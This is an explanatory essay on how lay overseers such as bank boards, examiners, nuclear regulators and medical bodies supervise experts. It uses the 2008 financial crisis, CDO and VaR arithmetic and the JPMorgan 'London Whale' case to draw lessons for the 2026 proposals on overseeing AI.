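# Lay oversight of experts in finance, nuclear regulation and medicine, and what it implies for overseeing AI

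## Who oversees experts, and with what powers

Lay oversight of experts is the supervision of specialists by people or bodies that have authority over them but lack their working knowledge. It is common. Bank directors are responsible for trading models that few of them could rebuild, nuclear commissioners license reactors based on other people's calculations, and judges decide whether a surgeon was negligent. Some of these overseers have done well, and others have presided over disasters, including the 2008 financial crisis. Their record is relevant to overseeing AI because AI systems now do work that the people responsible for them cannot fully check.

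A house buyer who hires a surveyor is in the same position on a small scale. She can read his report, ask about the damp patch in the hall and decide not to buy, but she cannot tell whether he was right to call the roof timbers sound. She is the *lay overseer* and he is the *specialist*, a term that also covers firms and AI systems.

*Evaluability* is how well an overseer can tell a good decision from a bad one, before or after its results are known. It varies a lot even within one house survey. Anyone can see a missing gutter, but rot that the surveyor overlooked may take two winters to show. If the surveyor wrongly condemns a sound house, the buyer goes elsewhere and never learns of the mistake.

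*Oversight capacity* is the share of serious errors that an overseer would detect in time to act on them. If surveyors made twenty serious errors and home buyers caught three before signing, the buyers' capacity would be 15 percent. Errors found after the sale don't count, though they may warn later buyers. Nobody can measure this share directly for a bank board or a nuclear regulator, because undiscovered errors are missing from the total. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries into failures, which are a biased sample.

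An overseer can have some capacity for oversight without a specialist's full training. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, treat the ability to detect failures as the fundamental requirement of oversight. They argue that detecting failures takes a fair understanding of the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to change. But instruments can supply part of that understanding. The paper's example is the speedometer, which gives a driver a better reading of speed than the driver's senses.

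### Authority on paper and in practice

The buyer has the right to decide, but if she simply does what the report recommends, the surveyor has decided for her. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. They built a small model of how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

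A principal has the right to choose among several projects. An agent looks into them and recommends one. (The first pair on their list of examples is a board of directors and its management.) The principal finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project that suits her best, worth B. If only the agent is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because a choice of her own might turn out much worse. His proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his aims agree with hers. Leaving aside what it costs her to become informed, she can expect:

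E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a board understands one proposal in ten and its managers understand eight in ten. The managers then have real authority 72 percent of the time and the board 10 percent. In the remaining 18 percent, nobody knows enough and nothing goes ahead. If the managers want nearly what the board wants (α = 0.9), the board still gets about 75 percent of the best possible result. If their aims are far apart (α = 0.3), it gets about 32 percent. Rubber-stamping is sensible for an uninformed board in either case, but the board gains more from learning when the managers' aims are further from its own. If it came to understand half the proposals, it would gain 11 percentage points with the like-minded managers and 30 with the others.

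So a board can rubber-stamp decisions even if its members aren't lazy. According to Aghion and Tirole, real authority tends to move to subordinates, whatever the organisation chart looks like, when one superior has too many decisions to make or too little time for each, or when several superiors must all agree before any of them can intervene. They note that directors who wait for the papers to arrive before getting involved usually have to approve the annual report as it stands.

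The model assumes that an agent either learns the truth or knows that he has learned nothing and admits it. This assumption is favorable to specialists because it excludes agents who are confident but wrong. A lay overseer has as much reason to fear them as to fear agents with a private agenda.

### Banks, reactors and hospitals

A US national bank has two sets of overseers. Its board of directors, many of whose members may have made their careers outside banking, appoints and oversees the senior managers. Government examiners then check the bank, including its board. Directors depend heavily on the managers they oversee for information, and even a director who suspects the managers starts from papers they wrote. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that charters and supervises national banks, advises directors in its *Director's Reference Guide* that they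 should receive "sufficient and transparent information from bank management", and warns that a director who breaches his or her duties may be personally liable.

Examiners have better access and much stronger powers. According to the OCC's *Director's Book* (2020), every bank must have a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate it on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A community bank, with assets of up to about $10 billion, has one OCC portfolio manager as its regular contact, while teams of examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks. The OCC can reject an application for a new branch, order a bank to stop a practice, fine people, and remove officers and directors. State agencies with their own examiners supervise about 79 percent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get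 a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to oversee nuclear power in the United States in 1946, and opened the way to commercial reactors in 1954. The 1954 law made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *History*. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would hold back the industry, which the *History* calls a difficult goal. Congress eventually split the two jobs in a law that President Ford signed in October 1974. The NRC started on 19 January 1975, the same day as a separate agency for energy research and development (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

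The NRC has up to five commissioners, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They need not be engineers, and some have been lawyers. A large technical staff reviews designs and inspects plants. The NRC can refuse a licence or order a reactor to shut down, so its formal authority over the operator is about as strong as an overseer's can be. In practice, the commissioners rely on the staff, and the staff relies on analyses that the reactor's designers and owners supply, so real authority can shift to the staff or to the companies it reviews.

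Medicine spreads the work over more bodies, each with a narrower remit:

- A hospital board appoints doctors and can restrict or end their right to practise in its hospital. Its members may include accountants, local worthies and a few clinicians.
- A medical council keeps the register of doctors and can strike a doctor off it. Britain's General Medical Council, reconstituted in 2009, gave half the seats on its governing body to lay people.
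- A drug regulator decides whether a medicine may go on sale. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to which manufacturers have had to show evidence of effectiveness as well as safety since 1962.
- A research ethics committee can refuse a study before it enrols anyone. US federal rules require at least five members, among them someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution.
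- A civil court comes in after the harm. A judge or jury with no medical training decides whether the care fell below the proper standard and what the patient should receive.

These powers differ most in their timing. Manheim and Homewood use "control" for steps taken before or during an activity to prevent failure, and "oversight" for policy and governance and for detecting failures afterwards, repairing them and creating incentives to do better. By these definitions, a drug regulator's refusal to approve a drug is control and a negligence verdict is oversight. Everyday usage calls both "oversight", but the timing affects what an overseer can achieve. A regulator that finds a flaw in a trial can keep the drug off the market, whereas a court's verdict on a surgeon's error, however sound, comes too late to protect that patient.

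### How lay is lay?

Whether an overseer counts as lay depends on the particular decision. The term can therefore cover a juror in a negligence case who knows no medicine, a bank examiner with years of training, and an NRC engineer who knows more about some reactor components than most people in the industry. A heart surgeon on a hospital board is an expert when the board discusses the cardiac unit but close to a layman when it discusses the hospital's pension fund. Trained overseers can also become more lay as their field changes, even if they forget nothing.

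Bank regulators are professional supervisors, yet in 2026 Stanley writes in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that they have signalled that generative and agentic AI (systems that produce text or code, and systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is advancing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Banks are using the technology anyway. State supervisors have tried to narrow the gap. Pape reports that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. Such a list makes an examiner much more likely to ask the right question, but it helps less with the harder task of recognising a bad answer.

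Overseers who know less than the experts they oversee have relied on six methods, usually several at a time. They can read a summary number, such as the most a bank is likely to lose in a day. They can accept a safety analysis when a full test is impractical, as with a reactor's defences, which only a real accident would fully test. They can count outcomes, such as deaths per hundred operations, without judging any single operation. They can bring in expertise by putting a banker on the board or stationing an inspector at the plant. They can have experts judge other experts, as a court does when each side calls its own surgeon. Or they can make the value choices themselves and leave the technical work to the specialists.

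### Sound decisions and right ends

Keeping the value choices requires someone who can tell them apart from the technical questions. This looks easy in the house buyer's case. The surveyor's opinion is worth more than hers on whether the back wall will stand for another thirty years, which is a technical question. But his training gives him no special standing on whether a cheap house with a doubtful wall is worth having because it is two streets from her mother, since that depends on what she wants.

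Oversight in all three fields involves both technical questions and value judgments, though people often talk as if there were only one question. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor of a given design will have a serious accident, but they can't calculate how rare such accidents need to be, given what the electricity is worth and who lives nearby. The AEC had to settle both questions, and a complaint that a safety rule was "excessive" could mean that it did little for safety or that safety was costing too much. Drug regulators also face both kinds of question. Britain's medicines agency must uphold standards of safety, quality and efficacy, secure supply chains and enable useful research, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023). Regulators can't use pharmacology to decide which of those aims matters most when they conflict.

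Aghion and Tirole's model separates what the agent knows, described by the probability e, from whether he wants what the principal wants, described by α. When e is low, the remedy is a better specialist or a second opinion. When α is low, a better specialist may make things worse, since he will be more skilled at getting his own way. The remedy in that case is to change his incentives or take the decision back. An overseer who cannot tell whether e or α is low is likely to choose the wrong remedy.

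Technical questions and value choices cannot always be cleanly separated. For example, how much statistical evidence a regulator should demand before approving a drug depends on how much worse it is to approve a harmful drug than to hold back a useful one. Technical procedures often contain such value choices in the form of a threshold that somebody picked decades ago, and a lay overseer who never asks about the threshold leaves the choice to the experts without realizing it.

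### The precedents in the AI debate

In 2026 both AI developers and their critics have used these institutions as precedents in their arguments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in June that the United States model its regulation of AI on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his plan, qualified third parties would have to test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block the release of any that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best comparison for now is with cars, airplanes and drugs, but that the most powerful systems may later look more like nuclear materials. By September he had turned to banking, citing its resident supervisors in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) to support placing outside evaluators inside AI companies.

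Others would base AI oversight on different regulators. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) called for a new agency and pointed to the NRC. He favoured a body of about five members with some independence from the President, though he doubts that Congress still has the constitutional power to grant that independence. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that in July the US government was considering a watchdog like FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had just proposed a similar plan with a board of independent technical experts.

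It is fair to doubt whether any of this applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses all over the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing fast in ways that are hard to predict. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right, but it works only for someone who knows how the policy did in its own field. The proposals of 2026 contain more about what powers an overseer should have than about how many errors overseers with those powers have caught.

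Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, objects that the evaluators Amodei proposes could only investigate and report, whereas bank examiners can halt a line of business, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close the bank. But according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), she concedes that supervisors with all those powers failed to prevent major bank collapses, and that after a crisis they are often accused of having been too close to the banks.

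## Reading a summary number: bank risk models before and after 2008

Before 2008, American bank supervisors had all the powers that Hill describes, but neither they nor the banks' directors had a clear view of what the banks owned. A large bank held too many positions for anyone to review individually, and the riskiest were among the hardest to understand. Directors and examiners often saw such a position only as a credit rating, such as AAA, or as a small contribution to the bank's *Value at Risk* (VaR).

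Overseers have to rely on summaries, and a good one can serve them well. But a bank's board may not notice for years that its risk figure is far too low, because large losses are rare even at badly run banks.

### What the two numbers leave out

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts. For most of their history, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch judged borrowers one at a time. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch estimates in which the ten investment-grade ratings, from AAA down to BBB−, span annual default rates of only 0.02 to 0.75 percent. Because these ratings are so close together, an agency needs very good data to give a bond the right one.

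Even a correct rating doesn't show the economic conditions in which a default is likely. Suppose one bond defaults only if a hurricane hits Florida, another defaults only if the economy collapses, and the two events are equally likely. The bonds get the same rating. But the second fails just when the bank's other assets are losing money too, so a sensible investor would want a much higher return for holding it. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2007) called securities like the second bond "economic catastrophe bonds". They found that many of the products banks were building from pooled debt fitted this description but paid investors far less than comparable bets did.

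Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank should exceed, according to its model, on only a stated small share of days. If the one-day VaR at 99 percent is $50 million, the model implies a loss above $50 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR doesn't show how far above $50 million those losses could go. Suppose a trader sells a kind of insurance that brings in a little money every day but costs the bank $1 billion on one day in a thousand. The chance of a loss on any given day is 0.1 percent, below the 1 percent cutoff, so the position's 99 percent VaR is zero. Banks also usually estimate VaR from past prices, so a few calm years can make risky positions look safe.

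### Building a CDO

To make a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), bankers move a pool of loans or bonds into a separate company, which then sells claims on the pool, known as tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. In the simplest case that Coval and colleagues describe, the pool holds two bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of paying nothing and otherwise paying $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the bonds default independently, the senior tranche fails 1 percent of the time and the junior tranche 19 percent, though each bond is as risky as before.

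Larger pools allow bankers to make more of the safe-looking material. Take ten independent loans and a tranche that fails if three or more of them default. If each loan defaults with probability p, the chance that the tranche fails is:

1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸]

The terms in square brackets are the chances of no defaults, exactly one (which can happen in ten ways) and exactly two (45 ways). With p at 10 percent, they add up to 93.0 percent, so the tranche fails 7.0 percent of the time.

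A bank can then pool ten of these tranches into a new security, called a CDO-squared, which by the same rule fails if three or more of the ten fail. Putting 7.0 percent into the formula in place of p gives a 2.9 percent chance of failure, or about one in 35, compared with one in ten for the original loans.

But suppose the estimate of p was wrong and the loans really default 15 percent of the time:

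| | Loans default at 10% | Loans default at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Tranche of ten loans fails | 7.0% | 18.0% |
| Tranche of ten such tranches fails | 2.9% | 26.2% |

When the loan default rate rises by half, from 10 to 15 percent, failures of the ordinary tranche grow to 2.6 times what they were, and failures of the CDO-squared to nine times. The CDO-squared goes from being much safer than a single loan to much more dangerous. Under this rule, every further round of pooling makes the product safer if the default rate is below about 13 percent, and more dangerous if it is above. A rating agency that can't tell 10 percent from 15 therefore can't tell whether pooling reduces the risk or increases it.

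These sums assume that loans default independently, but mortgages don't, because a recession or a fall in house prices hits many borrowers at once. Suppose the economy is good in three years out of four, when 5 percent of loans default, and bad in the fourth, when 25 percent do. The average is still 10 percent, and the correlation between any two loans is only about 0.08. The ordinary tranche now fails 12.7 percent of the time. The CDO-squared fails 23.1 percent of the time instead of 2.9, even though the estimate of average defaults was right. Almost all of the CDO-squared's failures come in the bad year, when it has a 92 percent chance of failing. Pooling had protected the investor against borrowers' separate troubles, so the remaining risk depended on the economy.

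Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistic version with 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting over five years and paid back half its value if it did. They set the default correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools. In every pool, a junior tranche took the first 6 percent of losses, a middle or "mezzanine" tranche took the next 6 percent, and a senior tranche took the rest. On Fitch's figures, the mezzanine tranche earned a BBB−, the lowest investment grade, and the senior tranche, 88 percent of the pool, earned AAA. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided them again at the same points. The new mezzanine tranche earned AAA, though it contained nothing rated above BBB−.

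That AAA rating was sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Raising the bonds' default probability from 5 to 7.5 percent lowered the rating to the BBB range. At 10 percent, the tranche lost half its expected payoff and fell below the bottom of the rating scale. Keeping the default probability at 5 percent but raising the correlation within pools from 0.20 to 0.60 reduced the expected payoff by a quarter and lowered the rating from AAA to C. For the senior tranche of an ordinary CDO, doubling the default probability reduced the expected payoff by only about 0.01 percent. Two securities with the same AAA rating could therefore lose very different amounts if the assumptions were wrong, and a director who read only the rating could not tell them apart.

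The real market had moved a long way towards the fragile kind. By mid-2007 the United States alone had 37,000 structured securities with the top rating, AAA. Agencies gave that rating to about 60 percent of structured products worldwide and to less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. Other structured products rose from 2.6 percent of the collateral in CDOs in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006, according to the Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues quote. Much of this collateral was subprime mortgage debt, which had a short history and came from similar places and years, so both the default rate and the correlation between defaults were hard to estimate. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 fell from a high of 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008. Agencies cut 27 of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007 to junk.

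Lay overseers could have done more to evaluate those ratings than they did. A director could not have recalculated them, but asking what would happen to a rating if the default estimate were off by half takes no training in finance, and anyone with a spreadsheet can do the ten-loan sum.

### A seller who knows which loans are bad

Better data might fix the problems described so far, because they come from bad estimates. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) studied a case where the buyer already knows the statistics perfectly, but only the seller knows which loans are bad. Economists had argued that a seller with one large CDO can reassure buyers by keeping the junior tranche, which shows that he believes in the loans. Arora and colleagues found that this protection fails when the seller offers many CDOs and chooses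 which loans go into each.

In the model, loans are grouped into classes, such as mortgages from one area to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. Each loan in a good class has a 50% chance of default, which is unrealistic but simplifies the arithmetic. The buyer can see exactly which loans went into every CDO and knows the likely number of lemon classes, but doesn't know which classes are lemons.

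In a made-up example, each CDO holds 100 loans and pays nothing if more than 65 default. With no lemons, it fails about one time in a thousand. If the seller spreads a modest number of lemons evenly across his CDOs, the risk hardly changes. But if he puts 30 into one CDO, it fails 45 percent of the time. So he does best by loading some CDOs with lemons and leaving the others slightly better than average.

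To catch the seller, the buyer must find a group of CDOs that draw too heavily on the same group of loan classes, without knowing either group in advance. If 50 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50. Some methods are faster than trying every set, but computer scientists have conjectured that none is fast enough for suitable problem sizes. This is the *planted dense subgraph* problem, which others have proposed as a basis for encryption. A buyer with unlimited computing power would detect the cheating, but no real buyer would, however rich. In some versions of the model, the buyer can't prove the cheating even after learning which loans defaulted.

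The result depends on an unproved conjecture, and Arora and colleagues say that faster algorithms would shrink the losses they calculate. The seller also needs many CDOs and private knowledge of which classes are bad. The size of the loss depends on the type of product. When a CDO pays either in full or not at all, as in the example, hidden lemons can cost the buyer more than the lemons were worth. With ordinary tranches, which lose value gradually, the cost can't exceed the worth of the lemons, though the buyer still can't detect the hidden lemons. Losses are larger for a CDO-squared than for a CDO of the same type.

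Nobody has shown that a bank did this, and Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge concede in a shorter article for computer scientists that historical data may never settle the question. They mention Goldman Sachs's Abacus deal, a well-known case of alleged cherry-picking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Goldman had let a hedge fund that was betting against the deal help choose its mortgages, and two European banks lost almost $1 billion. But the buyers lacked information rather than computing power. They didn't know who had helped choose the mortgages, and one sentence of disclosure would have told them.

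For an overseer, the main lesson is that transparency may not be enough. Even if a regulator forced a seller to publish every loan in every pool, buyers could still be unable to tell an honest pool from a rigged one. Controlling how the seller assembles the pools may be more useful. Arora and colleagues show that tamper-proof designs are possible, at least in their simple setting.

### What boards and supervisors saw

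The inquiries after the crisis produced a good deal of evidence about how much senior bankers knew of their banks' dangerous positions. Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which published its *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* in 2011. Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, and Robert Rubin, who chaired the executive committee of its board, told the Commission that before September 2007 they had not known about the group's exposure of about $43 billion to the most senior tranches of mortgage CDOs. Rubin had been co-chairman of Goldman Sachs and Treasury secretary, so the problem was hardly a general ignorance of finance.

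Prince also said that a warning that $40 billion of assets had a one-in-a-billion chance of going bad would have given him nothing to act on, since everything on a $2 trillion balance sheet carries some such chance. That would be reasonable if the risk really were one in a billion, but the probability came from the same rating methods that had gone wrong. The size of the holding, around a third of the group's equity, might have got more attention without a probability attached. In November 2007 Citigroup announced expected losses of $8 billion to $11 billion on its subprime holdings, and Prince resigned.

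At the Swiss bank UBS, the value-at-risk (VaR) figure relied on credit ratings, so directors who looked at both did not have two independent checks. According to the bank's *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008), risk controllers used the AAA rating of a CDO tranche to choose the price history for the VaR calculation. Prices for AAA products had barely moved over the five years they used, so even unhedged tranches added almost nothing to VaR. When traders bought protection against the first few percent of losses, the bank treated the position as fully hedged, and it largely disappeared from the risk figures. These senior tranches produced about half of the bank's mortgage losses up to the end of 2007.

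The insurer AIG failed because of a risk that its model did not cover. It had sold protection on about $79 billion of senior CDO tranches, and according to the Commission its model gave 99.85 percent confidence that the holders would never suffer real economic losses. But the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash collateral if the tranches fell in price or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Several senior executives, including the chief executive and the chief risk officer, told the Commission that they first learned of the collateral terms when Goldman Sachs demanded money in the summer of 2007. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency responsible for the whole group, had judged AIG's risk management adequate weeks earlier.

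Lehman Brothers' managers made the firm look better in the numbers its board received. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had left some of its riskiest property and private equity investments out of its stress tests, and that managers raised the firm's risk limits when it exceeded them. Lehman also recorded short-term borrowing against securities as sales of those securities, a practice called Repo 105, which took about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the second quarter of 2008. The directors did not know about Repo 105. Valukas found no good claim against them for failing in their duties, partly because they were entitled to rely on what managers told them.

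The SEC knew that Lehman was exceeding its own limits and did not make it stop. Since 2004 it had supervised five large investment banks under a voluntary programme that let them calculate the capital of their brokerage arms with their own VaR models. One of the five, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008 while meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. That September, the SEC's inspector general reported that SEC staff had seen plenty of warning signs at Bear Stearns, including heavy mortgage holdings and high leverage, but had done little about them. The SEC had also approved the firm's entry to the programme before staff finished inspecting the firm. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the SEC had formal authority over the firms' capital, but the firms had much of the real authority.

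All these cases are failures, but some firms with similar tools did better. In March 2008, supervisors from five countries compared large financial firms and found that those that avoided the worst losses had used several risk measures at once and had formed their own view of complex securities instead of accepting the ratings. Perhaps the safest conclusion is that a summary number helps an overseer who considers it alongside other evidence.

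### The numbers after the crisis

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress stopped federal regulators from relying on credit ratings in their rules, so when a new market-risk rule for banks, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines*, took effect in January 2013, it used other ways to measure the risk of debt. Regulators still let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed, and there is now much better evidence on what happens when they do.

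Germany introduced model-based capital rules for lending in 2007, which let banks choose between their own estimates of default risk and a more traditional approach. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual loans and found that banks systematically reported too little risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues estimated that the banks' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low, which is about as wide as the whole range of annual default rates from AAA to BBB−.

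Honest mistakes would be just as likely where they earned the bank nothing, so the pattern points to incentives. In the paper's 2014 version, Behn and colleagues also found that loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often and lost more money than other loans, although banks held less capital against them. The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about risk that was missing from the official estimates.

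The Basel Committee, the international body of supervisors that sets capital standards, also tested trading models by sending identical imaginary portfolios to 17 banks in nine jurisdictions (*Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2013). For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the resulting capital requirements was 24 to 30 percent of the mean. Results tended to vary more for more complex positions.

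Much of this variation comes from choices that a board would not normally see. When the supervisors made a few settings consistent across the banks' VaR figures, such as how many years of data to use, the variation fell by about a third. Banks also disagreed about how far the risks in a mixed portfolio cancel out. For the largest test portfolio, the reduction in VaR from mixing positions ranged from 60 to 87 percent, so out of every $100 of separate risks one bank counted $40 and another $13. The Basel Committee did not rule on who was right, and it argued that some variety is healthy because banks using identical models could all make the same mistake. But an overseer who sees only one bank's figure can't tell where it falls in this range. The overseer can find out with little effort by giving two specialists the same problem, without having to understand either model.

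By then the Committee was also proposing to replace VaR in its trading rules with *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst days. Expected shortfall would show the risk taken by the trader who sells insurance, whose 99 percent VaR is zero but whose average loss over the worst 1 percent of days is $100 million. It doesn't help if the model's probabilities are wrong or if the bank can pick its own model.

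### JPMorgan changes its model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. Traders in its London office had bought so many that the market nicknamed one trader the "London Whale". A Senate subcommittee investigated, and its chairman, Carl Levin, described the bank's use of risk models in a letter to regulators, *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2013).

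Late in 2011 the bank's senior managers told its Chief Investment Office to cut its *risk-weighted assets*. Regulators use this total, in which riskier assets count for more, to set how much capital a bank must hold. Selling enough of the portfolio to meet the target could have cost up to $516 million. One of the office's managers proposed meeting most of the target by changing the models instead. He estimated that new models would cut the total by $7 billion, and that real changes to the portfolio would cut it by only $2 billion.

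In January 2012 the portfolio's risk put the office over its own VaR limit and, for four days running, over the limit for the entire bank. Instead of selling, the office pushed through a new VaR model, which the bank's review group approved despite unanswered questions about how it worked. The portfolio's VaR halved on the day the model took effect, so the traders could buy more. In the first three months of 2012 the portfolio grew from about $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. In May the bank decided that the new model was wrong and went back to the old one, which nearly doubled the office's VaR. Staff had been typing trading data into spreadsheets by hand, and some of the formulas contained errors.

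The bank had better numbers all along. Its old VaR model still indicated the danger, and at the end of February another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year, almost exactly what the bank went on to lose. A senior risk manager called that result "garbage". According to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, it came early enough to have prevented the disastrous purchases in the second half of March.

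So risk models are not useless. JPMorgan's risk limits failed because the people they were meant to restrain could choose the model used to measure their risk. OCC examiners later found the bank using 40 VaR models that its own validation group had disapproved. The most telling clue was that, in figures the bank had to publish anyway, the risk of its derivatives had apparently halved overnight and then doubled a few months later. A lay reader could have asked why, and Levin noted that regulators had raised no objection at the time.

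### The case for a cruder number

If banks can manipulate complicated measures, perhaps overseers should use one that is hard to manipulate. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued for this with Vasileios Madouros in a 2012 speech, *The Dog and the Frisbee*. They pointed out that a dog catches a frisbee by running so as to keep it at a steady angle, without solving any equations of motion. The international capital rules had grown from 30 pages in 1988 to 616 in 2010. Haldane and Madouros favoured giving more weight to the *leverage ratio*, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for risk.

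They argued partly on statistical grounds that a model with thousands of settings, fitted to a short history, will tend to capture chance features of that history and then predict badly. They also had evidence from about 100 large banks that the leverage ratio at the end of 2006 helped predict which would fail in the crisis, while the risk-weighted ratio did not. This evidence comes from a single crisis, in which the risk weights on mortgage securities happened to be badly wrong, so it supports leverage limits in 2006 more strongly than leverage limits in general.

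The usual reply is that a crude limit encourages banks to hold riskier assets. Suppose a bank must hold $3 of capital for every $100 of assets, whatever they are. It needs as much capital for a government bond that pays 2 percent as for a risky loan that pays 8 percent. A bank close to the limit can't grow, but it can raise its profits by selling the bond and making the loan, and its leverage ratio will stay the same.

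There is some evidence that leverage limits lead banks to take more risk. *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* (Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, 2017) found that European banks that would be constrained by such a limit took on slightly more risk. They also built up more capital, and the researchers estimated that this increased the banks' safety more than the extra risk reduced it.

Banks can manipulate a simple ratio too. Repo 105 was a way to report lower leverage, and part of Citigroup's CDO exposure came from promises to buy back debt that did not appear on its balance sheet. But an accountant can catch such tricks by asking what the bank owes and to whom, which is much easier than rebuilding a VaR model. The current international standard requires large banks to meet both a risk-weighted requirement and a minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent. For a lay overseer, having both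 numbers seems better than having either alone, especially if someone investigates when the two diverge.

### Model-risk guidance in 2026

American regulators issued general advice on checking banks' models in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, models should face "effective challenge", which means that objective experts should examine a model critically and be able to get it changed. These experts need enough knowledge, independence from the people who built the model, and standing in the organisation. JPMorgan's review group lacked that standing, and the OCC doubted that it could challenge the bank's modellers effectively.

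The guidance gives banks a lot of discretion and contains no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank should normally validate a model before using it, but may use it sooner if it has an urgent business need and takes extra care. An office that has just broken its VaR limit could easily claim that it urgently needs a new model.

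The document covers other kinds of AI model but excludes generative and agentic AI, which regulators consider too fast-moving for definitive guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. The agencies' advice on validation therefore applies to a bank's credit-scoring formula but may not apply to an AI agent that reads loan applications and recommends decisions, even if the agent is much harder to check. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin issued with the guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

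## Accepting safety analysis where no full test is possible: nuclear licensing

A bank's risk model makes a prediction every trading day, so a supervisor with a few years of records can count how often losses exceeded the prediction. Nuclear regulators can't check predictions this way for the accidents that worry them most. Suppose a company says that its reactor's core will melt less than once in 10,000 years of operation. To confirm this from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, a regulator would need about 30,000 years of operation without a core melting, which would take a hundred identical reactors three centuries.

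Wrecking a reactor on purpose would be expensive and cause contamination, and it would still show only what happens in one kind of accident at one plant. So the AEC, and later the NRC, judged the applicant's calculations of what would happen in an accident, with some help from small experiments.

### Bigger reactors and a weaker barrier

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 515-megawatt nuclear plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. It expected to lose money but hoped to attract customers. Utilities then ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, according to the NRC's *History*. Designs grew to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts, although the industry had operating experience only with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts. Engineers called this "design by extrapolation". By the time Oyster Creek started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger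 reactors.

The AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew about sevenfold, so each reviewer had nearly five times as many cases. The designs also became harder to judge. Utilities mostly complained that the reviews took too long, and one executive compared them to the Spanish Inquisition.

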